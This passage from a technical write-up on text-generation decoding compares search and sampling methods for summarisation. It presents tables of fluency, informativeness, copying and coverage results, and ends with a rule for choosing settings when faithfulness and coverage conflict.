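ROUGE is still useful alongside a faithfulness measure. Maynez and colleagues point out that a check against the source alone is easy to game, since the article always entails its own first sentence. A decoder that always returned that sentence would get a perfect faithfulness score, and a sharp fall in ROUGE would be one sign that something was wrong.

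### Fluency and repetition

Search reduces fluency most in open-ended writing. Shi and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and its chat version continue news articles and passages from books. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. The best score is 100.

| Method | Base model, news | Base model, books | Chat model, news | Chat model, books |
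|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 40.1 | 13.1 | 58.3 | 80.7 |
| Beam search | 41.3 | 17.5 | 71.0 | 94.9 |
| Top-p | 95.2 | 96.0 | 76.8 | 91.5 |
| Contrastive search | 96.7 | 88.4 | 70.4 | 90.8 |

The base model's greedy and beam outputs were very repetitive. The chat model's were much less so, perhaps because its training examples contained little repetition, and beam search did about as well as top-p. So for instruction-trained models, repetition is a weaker reason to avoid search than it used to be.

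Contrastive search is deterministic and penalises tokens that are too similar to the text so far. It removed most of the base model's repetition without the drop in summary scores that sampling causes. On XSum, the base model's ROUGE-L was 27.5 with contrastive search, 27.2 with greedy search and 22.3 with top-p. The chat model's FActScore with contrastive search was 46.1, between its scores with top-p and beam search. Contrastive search is a reasonable candidate for generating long texts that must be accurate.

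Faithfulness measures do not detect repetition, because an output that keeps repeating one supported sentence contains no unsupported statement. Counting repeated sequences of four or more words within each output will find this repetition.

Good fluency can also hide errors. In Liu and colleagues' five-point ratings, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of all five models on informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier studies that asked for one overall verdict often found the models' summaries as good as human ones.

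### Informativeness

For 200 articles from each dataset, Wan and colleagues showed three raters the five summaries of each article and asked them to pick the most and the least informative. A method's score is the percentage of times raters picked its summary as the most informative, minus the percentage of times they picked it as the least.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, informativeness | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, informativeness |
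|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 30.93 | −8.2 | 36.16 | 3.0 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 27.64 | −23.8 | 31.15 | −20.5 |
| Beam search | 29.99 | 8.5 | 37.11 | 1.8 |
| Beam search with reranking | 30.08 | −2.8 | 36.42 | 1.0 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 28.66 | 31.0 | 35.27 | 17.7 |

Among the four methods that use search, lookahead had the lowest ROUGE-L on both datasets and the highest informativeness. Sampling, however, had the lowest score on both measures.

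The raters agreed poorly on this task (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.32 on XSum). But even if the three votes on each article were only as informative as one, lookahead would still lead the next best method by about three standard errors on CNN/DailyMail and two on XSum. The small differences between the other three search methods on XSum are noise.

The human references may not be informative either. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, raters gave the references for 50 CNN/DailyMail articles 3.32 out of 5 for informativeness and 3.87 for fluency, against 4.19 and 4.71 for BART's default summaries. Liu and colleagues' human references, by contrast, were more informative than the models' summaries. Reading a few dozen references before relying on ROUGE shows how informative they are.

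### Copying

Extra copying is a drawback if the product needs rephrased text. When Wan and colleagues added lookahead to beam search on XSum, the share of error-free summaries rose by 29.89% in relative terms, while MINT, their measure of abstractiveness, fell by 7.27%. They conclude that the gain in faithfulness is about four times the loss in abstractiveness.

The two percentages are hard to compare because MINT points and the share of error-free summaries are different units. Comparing outputs that copy about equally is more informative. Suppose half of the lightly copied summaries and 80% of the heavily copied ones are free of errors under both settings. If the old setting copies heavily in 30% of summaries and the new one in 60%, the error-free share rises from 59% to 68%, but only because more summaries copy heavily. If the share also rises within each group, the new setting has improved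 the lightly copied summaries as well.

The search can also reward rephrasing directly. Wan and colleagues changed the lookahead score to

h = 0.75 × BS-Fact + 0.25 × MINT

On XSum, using MINT, a measure of copying, in lookahead made the summaries more abstractive than ordinary lookahead did, but slightly less faithful. Any other measure of copying could replace MINT, so a team can choose how much copying to accept rather than leaving that to the faithfulness measure.

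### Coverage

Cautious decoders often leave things out. This happened when Xiao and Wang penalised a model's epistemic uncertainty as it described tables, with λ as the weight of the penalty:

| λ | BLEU | Fluent | Faithful | Covers less than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1 | 92% | 79% | 34% |
| 10 | 33.6 | 83% | 84% | 41% |
| 20 | 27.4 | 73% | 80% | 52% |

For one table about a competitor at the 2008 Olympics, the ordinary search named the event, the team and the score. The output at λ = 20 was only "thomas barrows received a total score of 164", which is safe but much less useful. On this evidence λ = 20 is a poor choice, because the small gains in faithfulness may be due to chance, while fluency had already fallen by 9 points at λ = 10, almost twice the standard error of the difference.

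Coverage can fall even when length barely changes. When Xiao and Wang applied the same penalty to image captions at λ = 80, the captions shrank by only 2% on average, from 9.31 to 9.12 words, but named 11% fewer objects. One changed from "a wooden cutting board topped with lots of food" to "a cutting board that has a bunch on it". A smaller penalty, λ = 20, improved another caption, which no longer mentioned a table that wasn't in the picture and gave the correct colour of some flowers.

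Their counts show how many correct mentions each penalty gave up for every absent object it removed:

| Penalty | Correct mentions lost | Absent objects removed | Lost per object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, λ = 20 | 194 | 56 | 3.5 |
| Epistemic, λ = 40 | 303 | 113 | 2.7 |
| Epistemic, λ = 80 | 666 | 169 | 3.9 |
| Aleatoric, λ = 1 | 445 | 83 | 5.4 |
| Aleatoric, λ = 4 | 2,754 | 225 | 12.2 |

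The epistemic penalty at λ = 40 lost the fewest correct mentions for each absent object it removed. Raising λ to 80 removed another 56 absent objects but lost another 363 correct mentions, about 6.5 for each. Even at λ = 80, the captions named more objects than the human references did (6,493 against 6,114), so the loss may matter less than it appears.

A decoder that avoids everything missing from the source can also leave out explanations that a task requires. In one of Liu and colleagues' datasets, the task is to write accessible summaries of scientific papers, with the technical terms explained. When they checked claims only against the source, the human references scored below the average of the five models. Their scores recovered when the check also used outside knowledge.

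### Choosing when the scores disagree

A setting can be better in one way and worse in another, so a single number cannot describe it. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) compare several settings in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*. Their system generates several summaries of an article, splits them into sentences, and scores each sentence for relevance and support in the source. It then assembles a new summary from the best sentences without repeating content. They tried three ways of choosing the sentences. The table shows the results for BART on CNN/DailyMail, alongside those for SummaReranker, an earlier system that picks one whole summary from several candidates. MiniCheck and AlignScore are newer automatic checks of faithfulness.

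| Method | ROUGE-1 | FactCC | MiniCheck | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaReranker | 46.6 | 68.2 | 93.8 | 88.3 |
| BART's own summary | 44.1 | 75.9 | 95.0 | 91.6 |
| Adding one sentence at a time | 41.5 | 78.9 | 96.2 | 93.0 |
| Integer programming over the whole set | 41.0 | 80.2 | 97.6 | 94.5 |
| Log-determinant, which favours varied sets | 39.2 | 79.9 | 97.7 | 94.6 |

A setting can be ruled out if another is at least as good on every measure that matters and clearly better on one. The log-determinant method can almost be ruled out, because it scores at most 0.2 points higher than integer programming on two of the faithfulness checks and 1.8 points lower on ROUGE-1. Integer programming scores 2.6 to 4.3 points higher than BART's own summary on the faithfulness checks but 3.1 points lower on ROUGE-1, so neither rules out the other.

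Human raters preferred the log-determinant summaries despite their lower ROUGE scores. In 100 blind comparisons, half with BART and half with Llama 3, they chose the log-determinant summary 61 times and the model's own 26 times. On a five-point scale, the log-determinant summaries averaged 0.43 points higher for consistency with the source and 0.89 higher for conciseness. They averaged 0.06 lower for coherence, probably because their sentences came from different texts. Only one person judged each pair, but the 35-vote lead is almost four times its standard error.

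When two real qualities conflict, it helps to fix a minimum for the one that the product cannot do without, and to choose the best remaining setting on the other. A tool that summarises medical records might reject every setting with more than 2% unsupported statements, then take the one with the best coverage. If no firm limit exists, the comparison needs an estimate of how much harm an error does. The more cautious setting is better if

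harm of one unsupported statement > (supported statements lost) / (unsupported statements removed)

where the harm is the number of supported statements that a reader would give up to avoid the error. Suppose one setting produces 5.4 supported and 0.6 unsupported statements per summary, and a more cautious one produces 3.8 and 0.2. The cautious setting loses 1.6 supported statements and removes 0.4 unsupported ones, so it is better if an error does more harm than four missing facts. That is probably true of a drug dose and false of a minor detail in a football report, so one model may need different settings for the two.
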